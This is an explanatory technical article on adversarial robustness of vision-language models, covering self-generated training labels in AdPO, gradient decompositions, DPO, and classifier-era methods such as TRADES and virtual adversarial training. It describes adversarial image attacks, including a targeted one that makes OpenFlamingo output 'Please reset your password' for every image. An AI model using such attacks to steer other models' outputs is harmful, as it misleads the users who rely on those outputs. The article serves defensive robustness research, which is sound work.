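# Training vision-language models on their own labels: distribution shift, adversarial images and copied errors

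## What are self-generated labels, and what kind of distribution shift are they meant to avoid?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make the model describe something else entirely. The usual defence is to train the model on altered images, which requires a target for each one, meaning the text the model should produce. A person or a different model can write the target, or the model being trained can generate it by describing the unaltered image. A target that the model generates for its own training is called a self-generated label.

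Schlarmann and Hein (2023) give a typical case of the problem in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. They used a photograph from COCO, a standard collection of images that each have several human-written captions. OpenFlamingo, an openly available vision-language model, captioned it "A herd of horses grazing in a field." When they changed each colour value by at most 1 part in 255, the output became "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket." With changes of up to 4 parts in 255, it became "Pitbull getting a flu shot". Schlarmann and Hein do not print the human captions for this photograph, so "Several horses stand on the grass" serves here as an invented example of one.

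A defence should bring the output for the altered photograph back to horses. The person's sentence and the model's sentence about horses are both true, so either could be the training target. In *AdPO*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) chose the model's. They argue that this avoids "distribution shift" as well as saving the cost of annotation.

### How the model produces text, and how training scores it

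Most of the models discussed here have two main parts. An image encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a language model turns those features and the user's prompt into text. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, another open model, both take their encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar features.

The language model works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image and the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

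$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *x* is the image with its prompt, *y* is an answer of *T* tokens, and θ stands for the model's adjustable weights.

Training adjusts θ so that the target becomes more probable. The standard measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, which Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write as

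$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The sum normally covers the tokens of the answer and leaves out those of the prompt.

As an invented example, suppose that two captions for the unaltered horse photograph are both true, one beginning with "A" and the other with "Several", and that the model gives these first tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The first token adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss if the target begins with "A", and −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, if it begins with "Several". Training on the second caption will make "Several" more probable and "A" less so, even though both openings are correct. This part of the adjustment teaches the model how annotators start their sentences, not what is in the picture.

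### Adversarial images and adversarial training

An adversarial image is an image that someone has changed by a small, bounded amount in order to alter a model's output. The unchanged original is called the clean image. Computers usually store each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. Under a bound of 2/255, each number can change by at most 2, or about 0.8% of the full range. Under a bound of 4/255, it can change by at most 4, or about 1.6%. This is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no single number in the change δ is larger than the bound ε. The bound doesn't limit how many numbers change. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 of them, and an attacker can change them all, which helps explain how such a faint change can have a large effect on the output.

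An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack has to produce a sentence the attacker chose. With full access to OpenFlamingo's weights and a bound of 4/255, Schlarmann and Hein got the model to output "Please reset your password" for every COCO image they tried. At 1/255, without example images in the prompt, they succeeded for about half of the images.

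Researchers score a model on clean images (clean performance) and on images under attack (robust performance). For captions, the usual score is CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to distinctive words. The lowest possible score is zero, and good systems score above 100. Schlarmann and Hein found that human captions shuffled at random among the images score about 3. Because CIDEr compares wording, an accurate caption can lose points for using unusual words. This can favour models trained on human captions over models trained on their own, since human captions are closer in wording to the ones used for scoring.

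Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. In the form that Malik and colleagues use, it is a worst-case minimisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the permitted image change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, and a new attack is needed as the weights change. The target *y* is the same for the clean and altered images, so the model should still produce the text that suited the original. The attack also depends on *y*, because it pushes the output away from that text. Some methods attack the encoder's features instead, so the choice of text matters only in the outer step.

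### Three different shifts

Distribution shift means that the data in one setting differ statistically from the data in another. For a vision-language model under adversarial training, the term can refer to at least three differences. To tell them apart, it helps to write the training data as images drawn from a distribution *p*(*x*) and answers drawn from *p*(*y* | *x*).

**A shift in the answers.** The images stay the same, but the answers in the training data differ from those that the model would give. This is target mismatch, and "Several" against "A" is a miniature of it. Content can differ as well as wording: a person may write six words where the model produces a paragraph, or name a breed where the model stops at "horse". A common measure of the gap is the KL divergence,

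$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If 60% of annotators begin with "Several" and 40% with "A", while the model's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence for that first token is about 0.75. Averaged over many human captions, the cross-entropy loss equals this divergence plus a constant that the model cannot affect. Minimising the loss therefore pulls the model towards the annotators' habits, whether or not anyone wanted that. One possible cost is forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through training on new data.

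If the targets are instead drawn at random from the model's own output distribution for the clean image, the mismatch on that image is zero when they are sampled, because the targets and the model's output have the same distribution. The mismatch is not quite zero if the software always picks the most probable token, because those captions vary less than the model's full distribution. They are still usually much closer to it than captions from another source.

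The distribution of images, *p*(*x*), can change between training and use. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports results for CLIP encoders trained with TeCoA, an adversarial training method that uses human class names as targets. Training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 80.1%, but accuracy on ObjectNet, a separate collection of everyday objects, fell from 68.9% to 47.6%. Part of that fall may come from the targets rather than the photographs. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, blame TeCoA's reliance on one fixed list of class names.

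Their own method, FARE, makes a cleaner test because it uses no human labels. It trains the encoder to give an altered image the features that the original CLIP encoder gave the clean one. In the figures from Wang and colleagues, FARE lost 1.0 point on ImageNet and 15.5 on ObjectNet. It kept more than TeCoA did, but a target taken from the model itself plainly did not make the choice of training images harmless. (Some of the 15.5 points may be a general price of robustness that is higher on harder photographs. The figures cannot separate the two.)

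An attacker creates the shift from clean to adversarial inputs. Schlarmann and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 with the original CLIP encoder had a CIDEr score of 115.5 on clean COCO images, which fell to 4.0 under attack at 2/255 and 3.1 at 4/255, about the level of shuffled captions. Adversarial training deliberately includes this shift in the training data because the model has to learn to handle it.

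Self-generated labels directly address only the shift in the answers, because replacing a caption changes *y* but not the image *x*. They could also help with the shift in the images indirectly. As Liu and colleagues point out, a method that needs no annotation is easier to apply to new image data, so a developer could in principle train on photographs from the place where the model will be used. But they trained on ImageNet, so their experiments do not use this advantage.

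### Who writes the label, and when

A human label is a class name, caption or answer that a person wrote, such as TeCoA's class names or COCO's captions. An other-model label comes from a different model, usually a stronger one. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained their own encoder on an even mixture of web captions and model-generated captions. Papers often group such captions with self-generated ones as "synthetic data" or "pseudo-labels", but in terms of target mismatch they are closer to human labels, because the model in training has to learn the stronger model's typical length, vocabulary and level of detail.

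It also makes its own mistakes. *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4V to grade answers about images and found that it agreed with human judges in 83.1% of 100 comparisons. In one disagreement, GPT-4V marked down a correct answer about a white-framed clock on a wall because, according to its explanation, the picture contained no such clock.

A self-generated label comes from the model in training or from a frozen copy of it. FARE uses a frozen copy of the original encoder to supply the targets throughout training (these are features rather than text, but they serve the same purpose). In AdPO the labeller changes, since the model generates new captions while its encoder is being adjusted. Researchers call answers sampled from the current model on-policy data and answers from any other source off-policy data, so a frozen copy's labels are on-policy only at the start. As training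 moves the model away from its copy, some target mismatch returns. The advantage of a frozen copy is that its labels stay fixed, whereas a changing labeller can drift and shift the targets.

### Training on pairs of answers

Cross-entropy uses one target per input. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), on which AdPO builds, uses two: a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the same model before training. The standard loss is

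$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly a given change in the ratios counts. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1.

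Suppose the preferred and rejected captions both start with probability 0.02. The model and the reference assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. If training then doubles the preferred caption's probability to 0.04 and halves the rejected caption's to 0.01, the difference between the logarithms is ln 4, or 1.386. Multiplying this by 0.1 and applying σ gives 0.535, so the loss drops to 0.626.

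The same drop can also occur when both captions become less probable. If the preferred caption falls to 0.01 and the rejected one to 0.0025, the difference is again ln 4 and the loss is again 0.626, although the preferred caption is now half as probable. DPO rewards the gap between the two answers and does not guarantee that the better one becomes more likely. AdPO uses the model's caption for the clean image as the preferred answer and its caption for the adversarial image as the rejected one. Liu and colleagues add a second loss that trains directly on the preferred caption.

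### The claim

Liu and colleagues claim that using the model's own text as the label "effectively mitigates distribution shift issues, thus concentrating attention on the adversarial images themselves". Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025) had already used the same words in the April 2025 preprint of *AdPO*. Neither version specifies which shift is meant. Target mismatch is the sensible reading to examine, because it is the only one in which the labels themselves reduce the shift.

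The first of the sentence's two claims is that self-generated labels reduce the shift. Liu and colleagues cite *Silkie* for this, which is an odd choice. In *Silkie*, Li and colleagues collected answers from 12 models, had GPT-4V score them, and used the resulting preferences to train Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO. Qwen-VL-Chat was one of the 12, so a few of the answers were its own, but *Silkie* does not compare those with the rest or discuss distribution shift.

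Its closest evidence is a side experiment that always treated GPT-4V's answer as the preferred one. On MME, a benchmark with separate scores for perception and cognition, this raised Qwen-VL-Chat's perception score slightly, from 1440.5 to 1460.9, and lowered its cognition score from 362.5 to 353.6. Preferences based on GPT-4V's scores for the whole pool of answers raised both, to 1539.6 and 397.1. A stronger model's answers may be difficult training targets for a weaker one, but the results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that scored comparisons provide more information than a fixed rule about which answer is preferred. A direct test would keep the images, the attack and the loss the same, change only the source of the captions, and measure how much the model changes on clean inputs.

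The second assertion is that less shift concentrates learning on the adversarial images. The intuition is that a model with no new phrasing to pick up has only the attack left to learn from, though whether the gradients show this is a separate question. The second assertion does not follow from the first alone. Suppose the model had captioned the clean photograph "A herd of cows grazing in a field", a hallucination, since the photograph has no cows in it. The target mismatch would be just as small, and training would push the model just as strongly to give that caption for the attacked photograph. Evidence for the second assertion therefore has to include robust performance measured against what is in the pictures, because a measure of agreement with the model's earlier captions would count the cow caption as a success.

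## Why might self-generated labels focus training on adversarial inputs?

The gradient of the loss, which training uses to adjust the model, determines whether a label trains the model to resist an attack or to change its wording. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The gradient has one number per score. Training raises the score if that number is negative and lowers it if it is positive.

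### Prediction minus target

Let $z_k$ be the score of token *k*, and $r_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ its probability. If the target gives token *k* the probability $c_k$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\sum_k c_k \log r_k = -\sum_k c_k z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The right-hand side uses the fact that the target probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating with respect to $z_k$ leaves

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = r_k - c_k$$

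which is the prediction minus the target. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, use this identity to compare ways of fine-tuning text-only language models. They also run it backwards. Subtracting the gradient of any differentiable token-level loss from the model's prediction gives the target towards which that loss moves the model.

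For one photograph and one position in the answer, let *p* be the model's prediction for the clean image, *a* its prediction for the adversarial image, and *q* the distribution of words that people would write there. Training on the adversarial image with human labels has the gradient *a* − *q*, which splits into two parts:

$$a - q = (a - p) + (p - q)$$

The attack term, *a* − *p*, is the change in the prediction caused by the attack. The mismatch term, *p* − *q*, is the gap between the model and the annotators, which would exist without any attack. A self-generated label makes *p* the target, so only the attack term remains. This is the simplest way to explain the claim that such labels concentrate training on the adversarial images, although Liu and colleagues give no derivation.

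Suppose, as an invented example, that the vocabulary has only three words:

| | dog | puppy | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction, *p* | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Human labels, *q* | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial prediction, *a* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Attack term, *a* − *p* | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Mismatch term, *p* − *q* | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Gradient with human labels, *a* − *q* | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

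Both kinds of label push "cat" down equally hard, because the annotators' labels and the clean model assign it the same probability. The attack lowered the probability of "dog" by 0.6 and that of "puppy" by only 0.1, and a self-generated label pushes the two words back up in those proportions. Human labels instead put most of the upward push on "puppy", which the attack hardly changed.

Self-generated labels mainly change the direction of the gradient, not its size. The two gradients have similar lengths, 0.93 and 0.88. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. Here, the cosine between the human-label gradient and the attack term is 0.81, so human labels still provide most of the correction for the attack.

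That changes as the model becomes more robust. Suppose training has nearly undone the attack, so that *a* is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the clean prediction is unchanged. The attack term has shrunk to (−0.1, 0, 0.1), but the mismatch term is as large as before. The gradient with human labels is now (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), and its cosine with the attack term is −0.28. Training would push "dog" down even though the attack still keeps it below its clean probability. In a real run, the mismatch would probably shrink too, but only because the model had learnt the annotators' wording and its clean prediction had moved towards theirs. If this is right, self-generated labels should make little difference at first, when attacks wreck the output completely, and more later on.

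Training changes the scores only by changing the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is the gradient for the scores multiplied by a matrix that describes how each score depends on each weight. Multiplication distributes over the sum, so the two terms still contribute separately to the weight gradient. The mismatch term may do more harm in methods such as AdPO, which adjust only the image encoder. The tendency to write "dog" instead of "puppy" comes largely from the language model. If the language model is frozen, training can match the annotators' wording only by changing the image features, which other answers also rely on.

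### Distraction or correction

The numbers in the table fit two different situations. In the first, the model and the annotators differ only in wording, because the annotators prefer the word "puppy". The mismatch term is then a distraction, and training is better without it. In the second, the animal is eight weeks old, the user has asked about its age and the model has mistaken it for an adult. The mismatch term is then the correction, and using a self-generated label removes it. The term is (0.4, −0.4, 0) in both cases, and we can't tell from *p*, *q* or *a* which case applies. The argument over self-generated labels is about this trade-off between removing distractions and losing corrections.

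Xie and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in text-only training. When a model gives a labelled word a low probability, the label may be doubtful or arbitrary, or the model may lack the knowledge the label was meant to supply. They tested a method that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives the labelled word a probability of 0.6, the gradient is the same as if the target were 60% the label and 40% the model's own current prediction. In effect, the method replaces part of each external label with a self-generated one, and it replaces the most for words to which the model gives the lowest probability.

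This weighting did better than ordinary fine-tuning in eight of ten combinations of model and training data, six of them in mathematics and four in medicine. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on a collection of worked mathematics problems, average accuracy was 32.9% with the weighting and 16.7% without it. The weighting did worse for LLaMA-3.1-8B on medical data (38.6% against 47.4%) and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another mathematics collection (32.2% against 40.6%).

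In both exceptions, ordinary fine-tuning had raised the untrained model's accuracy by about 25 points, compared with at most 18 in the other eight combinations. This would be expected if relying on the model's own predictions does little harm when the model has little to learn from the labels, and more when it has a lot to learn. The evidence is only suggestive, because both comparisons use the score for ordinary fine-tuning, and a run that scored high by luck would produce the same pattern. The experiments also included no images or attacks, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had written the answers in one of the mathematics collections.

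To address this, Xie and colleagues added information from a teacher model. Where the model being trained gave the labelled word a low probability, they filled the rest of the target with a blend of the model's own prediction and the teacher's. This method had the highest average accuracy in all ten combinations. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, however, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.3 points, so in that case the teacher added little that the original labels didn't already contain.

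### Why the clean image adds no push

On a clean image there is no attack term, so human labels leave the gradient *p* − *q*. When the model samples labels from its own distribution, the expected gradient is zero. In the example, the model samples "dog" 70% of the time, "puppy" 20% and "cat" 10%. The gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for "dog", (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) for "puppy" and (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) for "cat". Weighted by those percentages, the three gradients average to (0, 0, 0).

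The same holds for whole answers and for the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

The last step follows because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists this as a standard lemma. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) is more explicit about the condition that the model sampling the answers must be the same as the model being trained.

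The gradient on a clean image is zero only on average over sampled captions, so training on a finite batch of the model's own captions will still shift its weights slightly in a random direction. A developer can remove this noise by using the full distribution *p* as the target instead of one sampled word, which makes the gradient on the clean image exactly zero.

Self-generated captions also change the context in which the model learns each word. During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the target caption, so with a human caption it learns to continue text that a person wrote. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) rewrites the ordinary fine-tuning gradient as an average over the model's own samples, but notes that this does not make the preceding human-written text on-policy, meaning generated by the model itself. Giving some human words less weight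 has the same limitation. In a self-generated caption, the model wrote both the preceding tokens and the token it is learning to predict.

However, this holds only for the clean image. The model would not write the clean caption for the attacked image, so the caption is off-policy for that input. Suppose the target is "A herd of horses grazing in a field" and the attack makes the model describe a giraffe. Training teaches the model to continue after "A herd of", but at test time the attacked model may already have written "A giraffe in", and it has not been trained to recover from that opening. Much of the useful gradient therefore probably comes from the few early words where the attack first changes the caption.

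### On the adversarial image, a penalty for inconsistency

With *p* as a fixed target, the cross-entropy on the adversarial image splits into a constant and a KL divergence, as it does for human captions:

$$-\sum_k p_k \log a_k = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k + \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{a_k} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, a)$$

where *H*(*p*), the entropy of the clean prediction, measures how spread out it is. In the example the loss is 2.09, made up of an entropy of 0.80 and a KL divergence of 1.29. To lower the loss, training has to bring the adversarial prediction closer to the clean one. The same identity covers whole captions. If the model samples one caption from its clean distribution and trains on it, the loss is an unbiased estimate of the full sum.

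Training on self-generated labels is a form of consistency penalty, because it penalises the model for changing its answer when an attack is the only change to the image. Virtual adversarial training and TRADES, two methods for image classifiers, use penalties of this form. AdPO's full loss is more complicated, but Liu and colleagues describe the simpler version, cross-entropy on the clean caption given the adversarial image, as the most direct way to make a model answer correctly under attack.

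Fixing *p* matters because, if the gradient also flows through the clean prediction, the model can become consistent by changing its clean answer to match the attacked one. Even with *p* fixed within each step, the model uses the same weights for clean and adversarial images, so an update that repairs its prediction on one can disturb its prediction on the other. The gradient on the clean image is zero, so training on that image's label neither causes this disturbance nor prevents it.

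### Greedy captions

Software often writes captions by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. The target in the example is then "dog" with probability 1, and the gradient on the clean image is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) every time. Repeated training pushes the probability of "dog" towards 1 and that of "puppy" towards 0, even though "puppy" was also a good answer.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the term sharpening for any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most confident in. Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling at low temperature (which exaggerates the differences between probabilities) all approximate this while the model is answering, and training on the resulting answers builds the shift into the weights. Sharpening improves a model if its most confident answers are also its most accurate, and the paper cites the success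 of several self-training methods as evidence that they often are. But sharpening also changes the model's behaviour on clean images, which the zero-gradient argument was supposed to rule out.

Greedy labels can differ from the model's clean prediction almost as much as human labels do. In the example, the KL divergence between the target and the clean prediction is 0.36 for greedy labels and 0.40 for human labels. For greedy labels, it falls to about 0.05 when the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.95. The direction of the mismatch is also less of a problem, because greedy labels strengthen the model's first choice, which is usually the word that the attack suppressed. At the start of training, their gradient has a cosine of 0.97 with the attack term. In the later situation, where human labels gave a cosine of −0.28, greedy labels still give 0.87.

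### Old labels

When an earlier copy of the model writes the labels, the mismatch returns and pulls the model back towards that copy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analyse a model that samples a batch of answers, takes several training steps on them and then samples new ones. Each answer has a reward, a number that expresses how good it is. They show that the steps on one batch move the model towards a fixed distribution, the old model's answers weighted by reward. Setting all the rewards equal in their formula gives the ordinary case without rewards, where the push on the model's output scores is the old prediction minus the current one. This push is zero at the first step because the model has not yet changed.

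When rewards are unequal, reusing old answers can speed up learning. If a model starts with a 1% chance of choosing the best of three options, Wang and colleagues' bounds, ignoring constant factors, are on the order of 10,000 steps when it samples afresh every time and fewer than 500 when it reuses each batch for long enough. This advantage depends on the rewards, which provide outside information about which answers are good, and a plain self-generated caption has no such information.

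In adversarial training, the pull back toward the frozen copy's predictions can also be useful because it counteracts drift on clean images. Suppose that updates on adversarial images have moved the clean prediction from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Labels from the current model match the new prediction, so they give zero gradient on the clean image. The frozen copy's labels give the gradient (−0.1, 0, 0.1), which pushes "dog" back up and "cat" back down.

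### A model that always gives the same answer

A consistency penalty has a trivial solution. If a model answers "a photo" to every image, no attack changes its output, so *a* equals *p* everywhere and the penalty is zero. Human labels prevent this, because a model that gives every image the same answer cannot match both "dog" for one picture and "cat" for another. The mismatch term therefore keeps the answers tied to the images as well as correcting mistakes.

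A model could also drift only part of the way towards complete collapse. An encoder that discards fine detail gives an attacker less to exploit, so training a model on adversarial images might make its captions vaguer. If the current model writes the labels, the labels become vaguer too, and nothing in the loss restores the lost detail.

The remedy is to keep the model close to the original. One way is to keep training on clean images with labels from a frozen copy, which by the identity above amounts to a KL penalty on any departure from that copy. Several of the fine-tuning methods that Xie and colleagues survey add the penalty explicitly. DPO's loss already includes a reference model. Liu and colleagues found that SimPO, a variant without one, did relatively poorly in AdPO. They suggest that the missing reference model may explain this, though SimPO also changes other parts of the loss.

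*TMS* (2026) gives a bound on how much an anchor can guarantee. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $\pi_\theta$ the trained one, and let the score for each answer lie between 0 and 1. Then

$$\big|\text{change in expected score}\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)}\right]$$

If the divergence is 0.005 on every test input, the average score can change by at most 0.1. At 0.5 the bound reaches 1, which rules nothing out because the average score can never change by more than that. The divergence for a whole answer is summed over its tokens, so a 50-token caption reaches 0.5 with an average of 0.01 per token. For long captions, the theorem is more a reason to keep the divergence small than a usable guarantee. It also limits improvement as well as decline, so an anchor that keeps a model close to its old successes also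 keeps it close to its old mistakes.

### What a fair test would look like

To isolate the effect of where the answers come from, a test has to keep their length, the images, the attack and the loss the same. Existing comparisons tend to change several of these at once. *Silkie* compares training on 1,400 preference pairs ranked by GPT-4V with training on 1,400 pairs from RLHF-V, a human-annotated dataset. The GPT-4V pairs improved perception scores, while the human pairs reduced hallucination but lowered scores on cognition and on MM-Vet, a benchmark of mixed visual skills. However, the two sets used different prompts, and *Silkie* attributes the difference in results to the narrow range of RLHF-V. The ablations in *AdPO* change the loss or which weights are trained, but none changes only the source of the captions.

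The adversarial images will differ between runs because the attack has to adapt to the model as it changes. However, every run can use the same attack method, with the same bound, number of steps and quantity to maximise. An attack on the encoder's features, such as AdPO's, is the simplest choice because it does not depend on the caption.

Caption length matters because the loss is a sum over tokens. A 60-token caption contributes six times as many terms as a 10-token one, so switching from short human captions to long generated ones also changes the strength of training. Length can also affect preference training. When Li and colleagues always treated the longest answer as preferred, Qwen-VL-Chat's perception score on MME fell by about 3%. To control for length, an experimenter could ask the model for one-sentence captions, match them to human captions of similar length and average the loss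 over tokens.

Five sources of answers would separate most of the explanations:

| Source of the answers | What it would help to isolate |
|---|---|
| People | The baseline |
| People, reworded by the model in training | The effect of wording, with human content kept |
| A frozen copy of the model | The further effect of replacing human content |
| The model as it currently stands | The effect of updating the labeller |
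| A different model | Whether the text has to be the model's own |

The reworded captions are the most informative, since they bear directly on whether the mismatch term is a distraction or a correction. If they do as well as the model's own captions, wording was the problem. If they do better, the human content was worth keeping. (Someone would have to check that the rewording had not slipped the model's mistakes back in.)

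The experimenter could also measure concentration directly by recording *p* and *a* for each token and computing the cosine between the training gradient and the attack term during training. A high cosine would support the proposed mechanism, but the test would still need questions about clean and attacked images with human-checked answers, preferably answers that do not depend on wording.

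## What did image classifiers show about adversarial training without human labels?

An image classifier picks one class from a fixed list, so researchers can count exactly how often it is right. Between 2016 and 2021, they used classifiers to study how much adversarial training depends on human labels. This training can use human labels to build the attack, as the target for the altered image, and as the target for the clean image. Researchers removed the labels from these three roles roughly in that order.

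### Label leaking

The trouble with using the true label in the attack came to light when Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Google's Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet. One of their attacks was the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the full bound in a single step:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y)\big)$$

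Here *y* is the true class. After training on this attack, the model classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images under attack at 8/255. An attack should not make images easier to recognise, so Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the alteration was revealing the true class, an effect they called label leaking. A single step computed from the true label produces a simple, predictable pattern, and the network can learn during training which pattern goes with which class. The robust score then partly measures how well the network infers the class from the attack's pattern.

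They recommended building single-step attacks from the model's most likely predicted class. The change to the image then depends only on the original image and the model, so it cannot add information about the true class that the model did not already have.

This advice was mainly about testing. Training on attacks built from the predicted class helped little: at a perturbation size of 4/255, it gave 42.0% accuracy, compared with 39.0% without adversarial training. Training on attacks that steer towards the least likely class gave 75.1%, and Kurakin and colleagues used those attacks for their main experiments. The training target was always the human label, so label leaking is a reason to keep human labels out of the attack, but not in itself a reason to train on the model's own labels.

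Single-step training had a bigger problem than label leaking, which was weak protection against multi-step attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked their main model with many small steps at 16/255, its accuracy fell to 1.5%. Later defences trained on multi-step attacks. This also removed most of the concern about leaking, because Kurakin and colleagues had found none with these attacks, which they attributed to the resulting patterns being more varied and harder to predict.

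### Penalties for inconsistency

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, took the human label out of the target as well. Their method adds a penalty for each image:

$$\mathcal{R}(x; \theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

The bar on $\bar\theta$ means the current weights are held fixed, so the prediction on the clean image serves as a "virtual" label. The bound here limits the overall length of the change rather than its largest single entry. The full loss is the ordinary loss on labelled images plus the average penalty over all images, labelled or not.

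To find the worst δ, Miyato and colleagues start from a tiny random change, compute the gradient of the divergence at that point and rescale it to length ε. They don't start from δ = 0 because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero and gives the attack no direction.

The adversarial training was meant to improve accuracy on clean images when labels are scarce. With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 14.87%. Replacing the adversarial changes with random ones raised it to 18.56%, so the direction of the change mattered.

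Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, applied a similar penalty to robustness itself. They divided the errors under attack into images that the model already gets wrong when clean and images that it gets wrong only after the attack. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

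*D* measures the difference between two predictions, and later work usually uses the KL divergence for it. Only the first term, for the clean image, uses the human label. The model generates the target for the altered image itself.

Unlike virtual adversarial training, TRADES does not hold the clean prediction fixed, and a strong enough penalty can push the model towards giving every input the same answer. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are points on a line and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that gets every clean point right fails on every point under attack, because the attack can always move the point into a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. As the penalty's weight, 1/λ, grows without limit, TRADES moves towards this constant classifier. The trade-off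 is milder on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES, with a larger network, reached 56.61% accuracy under attack at about 8/255, against 47.04% for earlier adversarial training with human labels as targets. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, later tested the released TRADES model with a stronger attack and measured 52.58%. Their reimplementation of the earlier method scored 47.10% under the same attack, so TRADES led by 5.5 points rather than 9.6.

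### Training on unlabelled images

The second term of TRADES doesn't contain the label *y*, so a developer can compute it on unlabelled images. Uesato and colleagues had reason to expect this to help, because a well-known adversarially trained classifier was right on 87% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 46% under attack. Misclassifying clean images accounted for 13 points of its error and changing its predictions under attack for another 41, and only the first problem obviously needs more human labels.

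The experiments compared two sources of targets for the unlabelled images. In one variant, the target is the current model's prediction on the clean image, as in virtual adversarial training, but the attack takes multiple steps. In the other, a separate classifier, trained in the ordinary way on the few labelled images, assigns each unlabelled image a class, which adversarial training then uses as the true label. Combining the two gave the best results.

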